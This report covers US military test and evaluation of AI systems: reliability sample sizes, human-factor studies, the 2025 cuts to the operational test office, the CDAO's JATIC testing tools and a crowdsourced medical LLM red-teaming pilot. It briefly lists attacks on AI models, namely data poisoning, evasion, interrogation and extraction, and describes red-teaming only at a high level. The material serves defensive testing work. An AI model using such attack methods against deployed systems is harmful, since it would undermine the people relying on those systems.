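If the software's true success rate is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that software at the bare minimum would rarely have a perfect run. If C is the confidence level, they need Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

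n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The inequality changes direction because ln(R) is negative. When R and C are both 0.9, dividing −2.303 by −0.1054 gives 21.9, so the test requires 22 trials without a failure. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, dividing −2.303 by −0.01005 gives 229.1, so the test requires 230.

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
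|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |

The 90% confidence means that software with a success rate below 90% would pass the 22-trial test less than one time in ten. It is not the probability that the software is good enough. Good software can also fail the test. A model that finds 97% of vehicles has only about a 51% chance of getting through 22 trials without a miss, so a sensible plan allows for some failures and includes more trials.

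The formula assumes that the trials are independent. At 30 frames a second, 230 frames of video last less than eight seconds. If every frame shows the same truck, the testers learn about as much as they would from one trial. Filming different trucks on the same flight is better, but the trials still share the weather, the camera and the terrain.

A standard correction for this divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per flight and ρ is how strongly results from the same flight are correlated, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 23 flights with ten vehicles each and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 230 trials count as about 62 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a claim of about 96% reliability instead of 99%.

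The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the system will be used. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* illustrates this with an experiment on trust in automation, although its 98 participants were Australian students and the researchers decided in advance when the automated aid would be wrong. They made 96 periscope images of ships by combining two classes of ship, eight headings, two ranges and three levels of visibility. The aid was right half the time overall, but it was right every time in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog.

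Anyone who tested that aid on only the 32 clear images would record 32 successes and no failures, well over the 22 needed to show 90% reliability, but the result would apply only to clear weather. To make the 90% claim separately for every combination of range and visibility, testers would need 22 trials in each of six conditions, or 132 in total. For 99%, they would need 1,380. Computers can process that many stored images in minutes, but flying that many missions would take far longer.

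### Testing with real analysts

After a readiness review, the Army Test and Evaluation Command runs the operational test as an exercise with ordinary analysts. The manual requires testers to evaluate workload, ease of use and the system's instructions. They must also check whether users can predict what the software will do, tell when it is operating outside the conditions it can handle, and react when it does something unexpected.

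Test participants are much harder to find than test images. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), a conference summary, estimates that most systems can get tens of participants at best. It also points out that a 95% reliable model can do worse in practice than a 90% reliable one if people have trouble making up for the more reliable model's errors. For example, if analysts catch only a tenth of the first model's errors, the analysts and model together are right 95.5% of the time. If a clearer display lets analysts catch six in ten of the second model's errors, they and the model are right 96% of the time.

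One common worry is over-reliance, when people accept the software's answer without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, has a design that testers could borrow. Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. The researchers recorded their decisions before and after they received advice, which came from either an AI or a human analyst and was sometimes wrong. Testers can use such records to count how often bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often people ignored good advice.

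An aid can do harm even when people don't follow it blindly. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a simulated search for underwater mines in which researchers varied how readily the software raised an alarm, but not how well it could tell mines from other objects. When it raised many false alarms, participants were worse at telling the difference, and less confident, than when they had no aid. Telling people about the false-alarm rate increased their trust in the software. A realistic test should therefore give analysts the same briefing they will get in service.

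Another undersea study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that automatic cues did not improve detection while people were alert. Performance with the cues held up as people tired, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An Army test that used only rested analysts would miss both effects.

These are laboratory results, and drone analysts may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to include a group of analysts who work without the software. Otherwise, the Army could learn that analysts do well with the software but not whether they would have done just as well without it.

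### Testing against an opponent

Fog does not try to fool anyone, but an enemy will. The manual deals with this under live-fire testing, which for most weapons means finding out how well they survive attack and how much damage they do. For an AI-enabled system, testers must also include four ways of attacking the AI:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to build or check the model
- evasion, which deceives the model in use, for instance with a pattern on a truck's roof
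- interrogation, which means querying the model to learn how it responds
- extraction, which means getting information out of it

The sample-size formula is little use here. It assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet, but an enemy who finds a pattern that hides a truck will paint it on every truck. A 1% failure rate in random trials can therefore rise to nearly 100% in battle. Testers have to think like the attacker, and they can honestly report only how hard they looked and what they found. The CDAO has its own software and red teams (staff who play the attacker) for this work.

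### The report, and the next version

After the exercise, the test organizations analyse the data and write reports on whether the system is effective in its mission, suitable for its users and able to survive attack. A useful report on the vehicle-finding aid would give the software version, the number of analysts and flights, the conditions that were and weren't tested, and every unexpected result. The report then goes to the officials who decide whether to field the system.

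If the contractor then updates the model, the 230 successes were, strictly speaking, achieved by the old version. Even retraining on the same images can produce a different model, because training involves chance, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may also change its behaviour. An update that improves night-time performance might make the software worse at recognizing trucks in snow.

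The old evidence still has some value, since a small change to a good model usually leaves a good model, but testers have to check. They can run the new version on all the stored images with little effort, and the manual requires them to automate tests as far as they can. But if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, analysts who have learned to catch the old ones may miss them. Testers can't automate that check and would need another trial with people to find out.

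The stored images also become less useful as a test over time. Each time testers tell the developers which scenes the software failed on, the developers learn more about what is in the test set and can fix those failures. The manual's solution is to keep adding images to the independent set.

The manual requires the programme manager to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must help set up ways to detect when incoming data have drifted from the training data, and to go back to an earlier version if the current one goes wrong. This work takes time, and the department's January 2026 AI strategy sets a 30-day deadline for deploying new models.

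### What is public about Maven

It is hard to find a public report that gives both the design and the results of a test of a Pentagon targeting aid. The closest case is probably Maven, the department's flagship AI project since 2017. GAO says Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which makes it much like the Army's imaginary purchase.

The first version of Project Maven's system went to the Middle East in December 2017, after six months of development, to analyze video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trial, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from a news report. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of objects or what counted as correct.

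Later tests were more structured. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon as operational tests of Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with tools for choosing targets and getting strikes approved. *Building the Tech Coalition*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the corps started with basic simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers changed the system between exercises. This approach is close to the early, repeated testing with real users that GAO recommends.

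In published results from tests with the corps, Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. That gap is real and large if each score came from hundreds of varied images, but if each came from only 20, it amounts to about 12 correct answers against 17 and could easily be luck. The comparison also omits the most important case, an analyst working with Maven. The figures are from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the current version.

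### GAO's review of testing policy

Most of what the manual requires depends on testers joining a programme early, before the contract settles who gets the data. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), which covered weapons in general rather than AI specifically, reported that this often does not happen. GAO compared the department's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles, regularly ask users for feedback, and use "digital twins", virtual copies of a product that testers can work on alongside the real one.

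The department's policies partly reflected these practices, mainly for software purchases and urgent needs. Its policies for the two purchasing routes that take most of the money spent on weapons largely did not. The Army would therefore need a test strategy built on repeated testing if it bought vehicle-finding software as a software programme, but might not if it bought the same software as part of a new aircraft.

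GAO also reviewed documents from eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that the programmes had used the companies' practices. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not sought testers' input on the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying the weapon. Air Force testers described cases in which getting models and data from the contractor took an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems. For an AI system, that delay could mean discovering a gap in the training data after the developers have spent most of the budget.

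GAO made 13 recommendations, four to the Secretary of Defense and three each to the Air Force, Army and Navy. They would require testers' input on acquisition strategies, repeated testing with digital twins, and written agreements on how users will give feedback throughout. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Some of the agreement came with reservations. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations GAO made to it but argued that its existing policy already met parts of two of them, which GAO disputed. The department called early input from testers a sound practice but said its testing policies could not require it until the acquisition office changed its own policy, which that office has agreed to do. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements outright. It pointed to existing language about working with fleet operators, and GAO replied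 that this was not the same as a process for getting feedback throughout testing.

The department and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not intended to do so and clarified the report. GAO itself calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", and testing often gets blamed because it reveals problems that already existed.

In November 2025, the same month the department responded, the Secretary of Defense ordered changes to speed up weapons buying, including modernizing test facilities, streamlining test requirements and reducing test oversight. The order came too late for GAO to assess. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E called for "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

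Closer cooperation would help with many of the problems GAO found, but AI testing also needs some separation, because the independent test images are useful only until the developers see them. A combined test team could still keep the images secret if someone outside the programme had the time and authority to insist on it. For major programmes, the natural choice would be the operational test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025.

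## The independent test office and the cuts of May 2025

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after a run of weapons failures. M16 rifles had jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, had performed embarrassingly in tests. This history comes from *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the 2025 cuts. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that also criticized the cuts.

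Three years later, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, had struggled for years to get the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley troop carrier loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in battle.

The services had their own testers all along. But the services also wanted the weapons, and an officer who reported a failure could be holding up his own service's programme. Congress wanted an opinion from someone with no stake in the purchase.

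### What the law gives the director

The President appoints a civilian as director, without regard to party and subject to Senate confirmation. The President can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Govinfo's edition of *Title 10* sets out these terms.

The director and staff are independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. The director reported to the Secretary of Defense personally until Congress removed that provision in 1993. A year later, Congress gave the director the right to take views straight to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a reprint of the current law, lists the amendments. The director can also see any department records the job requires and send observers to any operational test.

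For major programmes, the law sets a fixed order of events, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints:

1. The director approves the operational test plan in writing, including its funding. Testing cannot start before that.
2. The service runs the test. The contractor's employees may not help to conduct it, and a computer simulation alone does not count.
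3. The director writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defense committees of Congress.
5. The department can then decide whether to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, which is often about a tenth of the planned purchase.

Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary. The department can attach comments but cannot soften a bad finding before legislators read it.

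### What the director cannot do

The director cannot cancel a programme. The law requires a report before full production, but the report does not have to be favourable. According to POGO, the department went ahead with the F-35 fighter, and Congress paid for it, despite reports of serious deficiencies.

The law also allows the department to put a major system into operation before the decision on full production, in which case the director only has to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. This is a big gap for AI because a company can copy finished software onto thousands of computers at almost no cost. Software therefore has no real equivalent of a small first batch, and the decision that matters is when to start using it.

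Developmental testing is outside the director's control, too. The director may advise on it but cannot take charge of it.

A programme usually counts as major because of its cost, but the director can designate others as major. When choosing programmes for its oversight list, DOT&E also considers whether Congress or the department is strongly interested in a system and whether it provides a critical wartime capability. A low-cost AI targeting aid could therefore be on the list if the director wanted it there and had someone to monitor it.

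The office rarely rejects a plan. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, it approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, and rejected one of each. Both rejected documents failed to include the resources needed to check that computer models were accurate enough to rely on. More often, the office approves a plan with conditions, such as testing every intended capability or adding arctic or tropical trials. Its power to reject plans probably has most of its effect when these conditions are negotiated.

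Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could judge that year, it rated four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. In ten of its 28 reports on individual systems, early tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment.

### The memo of May 27, 2025

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It contained five orders:

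- The office had to stop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere.
- It would keep 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service.
- Everyone else would get a layoff notice within seven days. All the senior executives went on leave immediately.
- Contractor support staff had to go within seven days. The office could ask for some of them back after 60 days, with the Deputy Secretary reviewing the request.
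- Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, became acting director.

The memo promised savings of more than $300 million a year but gave no calculation. Civilian salaries could account for only a small part of that. Even if the department abolished 96 posts, each would have to cost more than $3 million a year to save that much. Most of the money would have to come from contracts and the programmes the office pays for.

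The memo attributed the figure of 30 to an internal study but did not identify who conducted it. In an August 2025 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Quade acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, was involved in the review.

### How many people the office lost

Published accounts put the cut at between half and three-quarters of the office, mainly because they count different things. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a defense official put the staff before the memo at 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. GAO counted 126 authorized civilian posts. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of these were filled.

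Vacancies account for the difference between 126 and 106, but GAO's number of filled posts is still 24 higher than the official's number of civilians. The two counts may come from different dates, or the official may have left out civilians on loan from the services. The memo sent those civilians back to their services.

Cutting civilian posts from 126 to 30 is a 76% reduction. Going from 94 people to the 45 in the memo, civilian and military together, is a 52% reduction. The second figure is probably closer to what happened to the office's staff, since 20 of the abolished posts were already empty.

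GAO also broke down the authorized civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

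The May column adds up to 89, which is 37 short of 126. The table follows the office's new structure, so it may omit some posts in units that no longer exist. The reorganization abolished two directorates, according to Military Times (2026). One covered networks, space and missile defense, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 civilian posts. Its total of 45 matches the memo's, but the memo's figure included 15 military staff. The January figures count authorized posts, so fewer people may have been at work. Space and cyber gained ten of the 15 posts, and land warfare, which presumably includes most Army programmes, gained one.

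The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, even as its number of authorized posts was recovering. In November, a temporary spending law paused layoffs across the government.

### What GAO counted and what the staff said

Between January and June 2026, GAO examined the reorganization. Some of its findings come from the office's records, and others are the opinions of action officers, the staff who follow particular weapons.

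The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. POGO's figures, 251 and 152, are lower because they include only programmes listed for operational testing, while GAO's also include those listed only for live-fire testing.

Layoffs do not explain all 92 removals from the oversight list. Some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled others, and the office merged some entries. The office also decided that certain programmes no longer needed watching, but that decision is hard to separate from the cuts, because an office with a third of its old posts has to be more selective about what it watches.

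In July 2025 the office stopped overseeing a portable chemical weapons detector, saying that development had stabilized and no major upgrades remained. The detector had completed its main operational test the year before, but its makers had since changed the software to reduce false alarms, and the retesting needed to evaluate it accurately was unfinished. The office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, the XM7, although it had earlier reported that the rifle and its electronic sight would probably suffer a critical failure during a 72-hour mission. It kept the rifle on its oversight list for live-fire testing.

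GAO also looked at "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster purchasing route to get prototypes and new equipment to troops. In February 2026, the test office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The cuts did not create this low coverage. Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes. The law does not list them among the director's duties, so covering them is largely optional.

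The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, manages the department's raw test data. GAO found that when work on the institute's contract stopped, the office's access to the data was disrupted for about two months, an effect that may not have been foreseen when contractor support was ended. The director still had a legal right to the data, but staff could not get into the archive. The action officers said the interruption was especially hard on those taking over programmes from colleagues who had just left. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can read classified material.

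The action officers told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and protecting radios and radar. They believed that weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. They also worried that the services might choose the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

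The staffing figures support the action officers' account of their workload, though the officers have an interest in a bigger office. In the four warfare areas, authorized posts fell by 55%, from 62 in May 2025 to 28 in January 2026, while the list of programmes shrank by 35%. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about 4.3 to about 6.2. This measure is rough because some posts are probably vacant and a missile takes more work than a radio. If the May figure leaves out posts that did similar work, the true increase was larger.

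The prediction about faulty weapons is less certain. GAO agreed that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Such a case would be hard to find, at least until the weapon failed, because nobody would have recorded the fault.

At least one smaller lapse is documented. In August 2025 the department's network testers carried out a cyber assessment of its cloud-based office software. The operational test office said it could not observe the assessment "due to staffing shortages" and planned to read the testers' report instead.

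The loss of senior executives may do more lasting damage than is apparent from the table. The deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in arguments with the services about tests. The office gave their duties to action officers at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale, who had no supervisory rank and took on the work on top of their existing jobs. The director told GAO that he was working to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts.

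### The arguments over the cuts

The department argued that the office had grown beyond its legal purpose and was slowing the delivery of equipment. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, presented the cut as a return to the office's "statutory intent as an oversight body" and a sign of greater trust in the services. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth made a broader case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Under this approach, the department accepts that more purchases will go wrong so that troops spend less time waiting for equipment.

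This argument has some merit. Delays can lead to deaths, and an office that does not run the programmes avoids most of the consequences of holding them up. The trade-off also works well enough for a cheap drone that crashes on its first flight, because the failure is obvious and the military can replace the drone. It works badly for a fault that appears only against a real enemy. For example, nobody might notice before a war that a targeting model mistakes camouflaged tanks for trees.

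The office also had work beyond its core legal duties. A department directive gives it several programmes, including one that develops tactics to make up for faulty equipment and another on aircraft survivability. Its March 2026 annual report still listed both. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

The cuts also reached work that the law requires. In the warfare areas, where action officers do that work, the number of posts fell from 62 to 17 in about a month. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the cuts could slow programmes and encourage the services to take shortcuts. That seems plausible, because operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the director approves the plan in writing, and programmes would have to wait if there were too few people to read the plans.

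Other critics were harsher. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganization "reckless and damaging". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, found it suspicious that the department weakened the office before proposing a much larger budget, but he offered no direct evidence about its motive. He gave Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, as an example of a programme that needs more scrutiny. The department could answer much of the criticism by publishing the internal study behind the cuts.

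### What Congress did

The annual defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, helped the office in one section and limited it in another.

Section 904 requires the Secretary to request a budget large enough for the director to do the job. It also lets the director hire research centres to help plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and requires the Secretary to ensure there is money for that. An older provision requiring "sufficient professional staff" did not prevent the cuts, but the new wording gives Congress something more specific to cite in budget disputes.

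Section 218 creates an alternative testing route for programmes that the Secretary chooses and, automatically, for new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware". The phrase is a little ambiguous, but it seems to include most new AI software. Programmes on this route don't need the usual test master plan if the service has a unified test strategy and a plan for the data. They are also exempt from the initial operational test normally required before full production. The director cannot require advance approval of their tests or insist on a particular method.

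In return, the director gets unrestricted access to the raw data for any of these programmes on the oversight list, and must evaluate them throughout their lives and report the risks to Congress. The government must own all the test data, which should help testers who have struggled to get it from contractors.

Suppose the Army starts buying vehicle-finding software under this route in 2026, and the software is on the oversight list. An action officer can see every result and warn that the Army has tested the software only in daylight, but cannot delay the test to make the Army add night flights. The arrangement suits software that changes every few weeks, because a single large test would soon be out of date. But replacing one approval with continuous analysis takes more staff time, and Congress passed the arrangement seven months after the department cut the staff. The department had until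 mid-June 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending act, Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026. In June, GAO reported that the office was analyzing its staffing and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

GAO made no formal recommendations in June, but it raised several issues for Congress to consider, including whether the law should explicitly cover middle-tier and classified programmes, whether the director has enough control over staffing, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

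In their August 12, 2026 letter criticizing the cuts, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse them and to answer 26 questions within two weeks. They asked for the studies behind the memo, the basis for the $300 million, and the criteria for removing programmes from the list. They also asked whether contractors or the services had helped choose which ones to remove, and how the office would measure its performance, including in duties that automation and AI might take over. On August 31, five days after the deadline, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described the letter but did not mention a reply.

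The next defense act may go further. The House version, Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the office's deputy directors and a repository for test data, two of the subjects GAO raised. It was still a bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed defense spending in summer 2026.

### The missing annual reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, by then the director, limited access to holders of a Common Access Card, the department's identity card, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. By August, the menu on DOT&E's *Legislation* page no longer included guidance or publications either.

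The department called the removal "a proactive measure" for operational security. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable in principle, since AI can search thousands of pages for patterns that no single page reveals. But the reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary would have saved copies. When POGO built a public archive of the files, it found that many were still on the department's site on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses.

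The removal may also be illegal. The director must give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no special protection, and POGO cites a second law that requires the department to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website. If POGO's reading is right, withholding future reports from the public would be as hard to justify as removing the old ones. It would also keep more information from the public, because people outside the department already have copies of the old reports.

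### What is known about AI programmes

Little direct evidence shows how the cuts affected AI testing. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop questioned whether the department could still test AI and autonomous systems properly, but did not name an affected system. The gap that action officers described to GAO was in electronic warfare. No public account identifies an AI system that went untested because an action officer lost their job.

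The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. One of the two abolished directorates was responsible for emerging technologies. Its staff may have moved to other areas, but the office no longer has a separate unit for them. In its March 2026 report, the office called for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. The department had already cut its testing workforce, and the office planned to study where those cuts had left gaps, including in emerging technology.

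Some of the work continued. During fiscal 2025, the office completed a report for a Senate committee about testing whether AI systems can survive attack. In July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed a joint AI publication with the CDAO and the developmental testing office. But the 2026 defense act lets the Secretary exempt programmes on the alternative route from test documents and approvals that do not fit that route. These could include parts of the AI testing manual.

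A Senate proposal for fiscal 2027 could move more of this testing elsewhere. If the department sets up a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, its commander would become the main operational test authority for those systems, according to PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment.

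## AI testing in the Chief Digital and AI Office and its 2025 reorganization

The operational test office usually evaluates a system late in its development, and only if the system is on its oversight list. Most AI projects need help with testing much earlier. The CDAO's test and assurance staff tried to provide that help by building software, writing guidance and running exercises for testers elsewhere in the department.

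The team described its work in CDAO's February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The team had found that programmes were paying for their own testing tools but still wanted department-wide support. Many testers knew little about AI, tools built for one military network or mission were hard to use on another, and few tools could simulate realistic operating conditions. The team wrote mainly for working testers with no background in machine learning, and hoped to get them about 80 to 90% of the way to a solution.

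### Shared testing software

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software libraries for testing AI models. The CDAO's test directorate opened a challenge to industry for it on November 21, 2022, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. By early 2024, it included new tools as well as existing open-source ones:

| Tool | Developer | What a tester can do with it |
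|---|---|---|
| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Split images into training, validation and test sets without skewing the mix of subgroups |
| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Use a model's predictions to find images that people may have labelled wrongly |
| Dataset analysis library | ARiA | Measure how complex a data set is, and how far new data have drifted from it |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Alter images to imitate realistic changes in the camera or the scene |
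| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attack the model with deceptive inputs and try out ways to protect it |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Map the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Turn test results into a standard PowerPoint report |

Suppose a tester has 10,000 images for checking software that marks vehicles in drone video, and 50 of them show a rare type of rocket launcher. If the tester sets aside a random tenth of the images for testing, the test set will contain five launcher images on average, but it has about an 11% chance of containing two or fewer. A tool like Terminus avoids this by keeping subgroups in the same proportion in the test set as in the full set. The tester still has to keep frames from the same flight in the same set.

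Next, the tester could add simulated haze to the images until the model starts to miss trucks. Simulation costs less than test flights, but it only imitates real haze, so it is most useful for deciding which conditions to try in flight.

To find out why the model fails, the tester can make a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that most affected the model's output. A common method is to cover small patches of the image one at a time and record how much the model's confidence falls. If confidence drops from 90% to 30% when the patch hides the road, but barely changes when it hides the truck, the model has probably learned to rely on roads. It may miss a truck parked in a field. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes plans to combine the company's two tools in this way, under a one-year, $2.2 million award for the second phase of the project.

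Teams that already had software for managing their models could add the JATIC libraries to it. For other teams, the CDAO offered RAVEN, a platform of open-source tools that stores models, runs tests in sequence and compares the results. This makes it practical to rerun all the model tests each time developers retrain a model.

### Four testing frameworks

JATIC covers only the model, and the CDAO started with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. It chose model testing because the same tools could then work for many missions, and because testers need to understand the model before they can test the rest of the system. The team also wrote four frameworks to help testers plan a complete strategy:

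- **AI model:** how the model and its data perform on several measures, given the limits that the mission and the wider system impose
- **Systems integration:** whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system
- **Human systems integration:** whether the system helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions
- **Operational testing:** how the system performs in representative missions, in a realistic environment and against a realistic opponent

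For the vehicle-marking software, the first framework would cover missed trucks, the second a video feed that arrives in the wrong format, and the third an analyst who cannot tell when to distrust a mark. The fourth would test for all of these problems in an exercise where someone tries to hide the trucks.

The CDAO team also supported tests of particular programmes and drew lessons from them. It warned teams that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when dividing data between training and testing, and advised them to save some data for later. It expected their first performance measures to be wrong too. It wanted developers to use test results to decide what data to collect next, which gives testers some influence long before anyone decides whether to field the system.

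### Who used the tools, and whether they had to

Staff at government-sponsored research centres and anyone with a military or other government email address could join the site that hosted the JATIC tools. Kitware also released its tools as open source, so people outside government can use them. There is no public count of the programmes that used JATIC or the frameworks, so it is hard to tell whether they had much effect on testing.

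The CDAO's public descriptions of these products do not mention any requirement to use them. The briefing invited programmes to try the tools and send feedback. In July 2026, the CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* still listed JATIC and the four frameworks as resources, alongside questions for teams to ask themselves, such as whether their performance measures suited the task.

The assurance team wanted some of its advice to become policy, partly to strengthen testers in negotiations. A contractor can more easily refuse a tester's request for training data if the request is based only on a recommended framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO standardize AI safety thresholds for purchases and arrange adversarial tests before deployment. These measures would give testers a firmer basis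 for objecting, although it would be hard to set a single threshold for both a targeting aid and an office chatbot.

### The medical red-teaming pilot

JATIC began with images, but by 2024 the department also wanted to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can produce fluent answers with errors that only a specialist would notice. One way to find such errors is crowdsourced red-teaming, in which a large group of people try to make the model fail.

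The CDAO ran a pilot of this kind with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. The military's health agency and the office that manages its health software also took part, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). The pilot followed a spring 2024 red-teaming exercise that offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

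More than 200 volunteer clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular large language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. Their prompts imitated real work but used fictional patients to protect privacy. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic biases.

Officials gave few details of the findings. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*) that the study masked the models' identities to prevent bias. Masking is good practice during a test because clinicians may be more forgiving of a familiar product. Preventing bias is a weaker reason to withhold the names afterwards, when a military hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which model did worst.

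The total of 800 is also hard to interpret. It averages about four findings per participant, but the public accounts do not include the number of prompts. The rate would be roughly one finding per five prompts if each person tried 20, but one per 50 if each tried 200. Even an exact rate would not predict errors in ordinary use, because the participants were looking for problems. Some findings may also have been duplicates or minor. The pilot is good evidence that clinicians can find many possible problems in these models, but it does not show how often patients would be harmed.

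The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark data sets for judging future products and to write a playbook for components to run their own exercises. Neither would by itself require components to do anything. Officials said that if the department fielded either use and it fell under the White House's recent national security memo on AI, it would have to follow the memo's required risk practices. In July 2026, the CDAO's testing page did not list the playbook or the benchmarks among its resources, though the office may have distributed them in other ways.

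### Where the staff sat in February 2025

A February 13 organization chart (CDAO, 2025) placed assurance and Responsible AI under different deputies. The deputy for acquisition and assurance oversaw assurance and two acquisition units. The deputy for policy oversaw Responsible AI, governance, strategy and international engagement. The staff who built test tools and the staff who wrote the Responsible AI Toolkit therefore had no common superior below the office's top leadership.

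Putting assurance beside acquisition made some sense, because testers depend on contracts for access to data and models. But it also made the same deputy responsible for both buying AI and checking it. The law protects the operational test office from that conflict of interest, but the assurance unit was an ordinary part of the CDAO and had no such protection.

The chart came a few weeks after Radha Plumb, who led the CDAO until January 2025, restructured the office. Plumb created a directorate to spread successful tools across the department and an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run quick pilots, mainly of generative AI. The changes were due to take full effect by January 6, two weeks before the new administration took office. Plumb wanted to avoid losing time in the handover, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential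 transition*.

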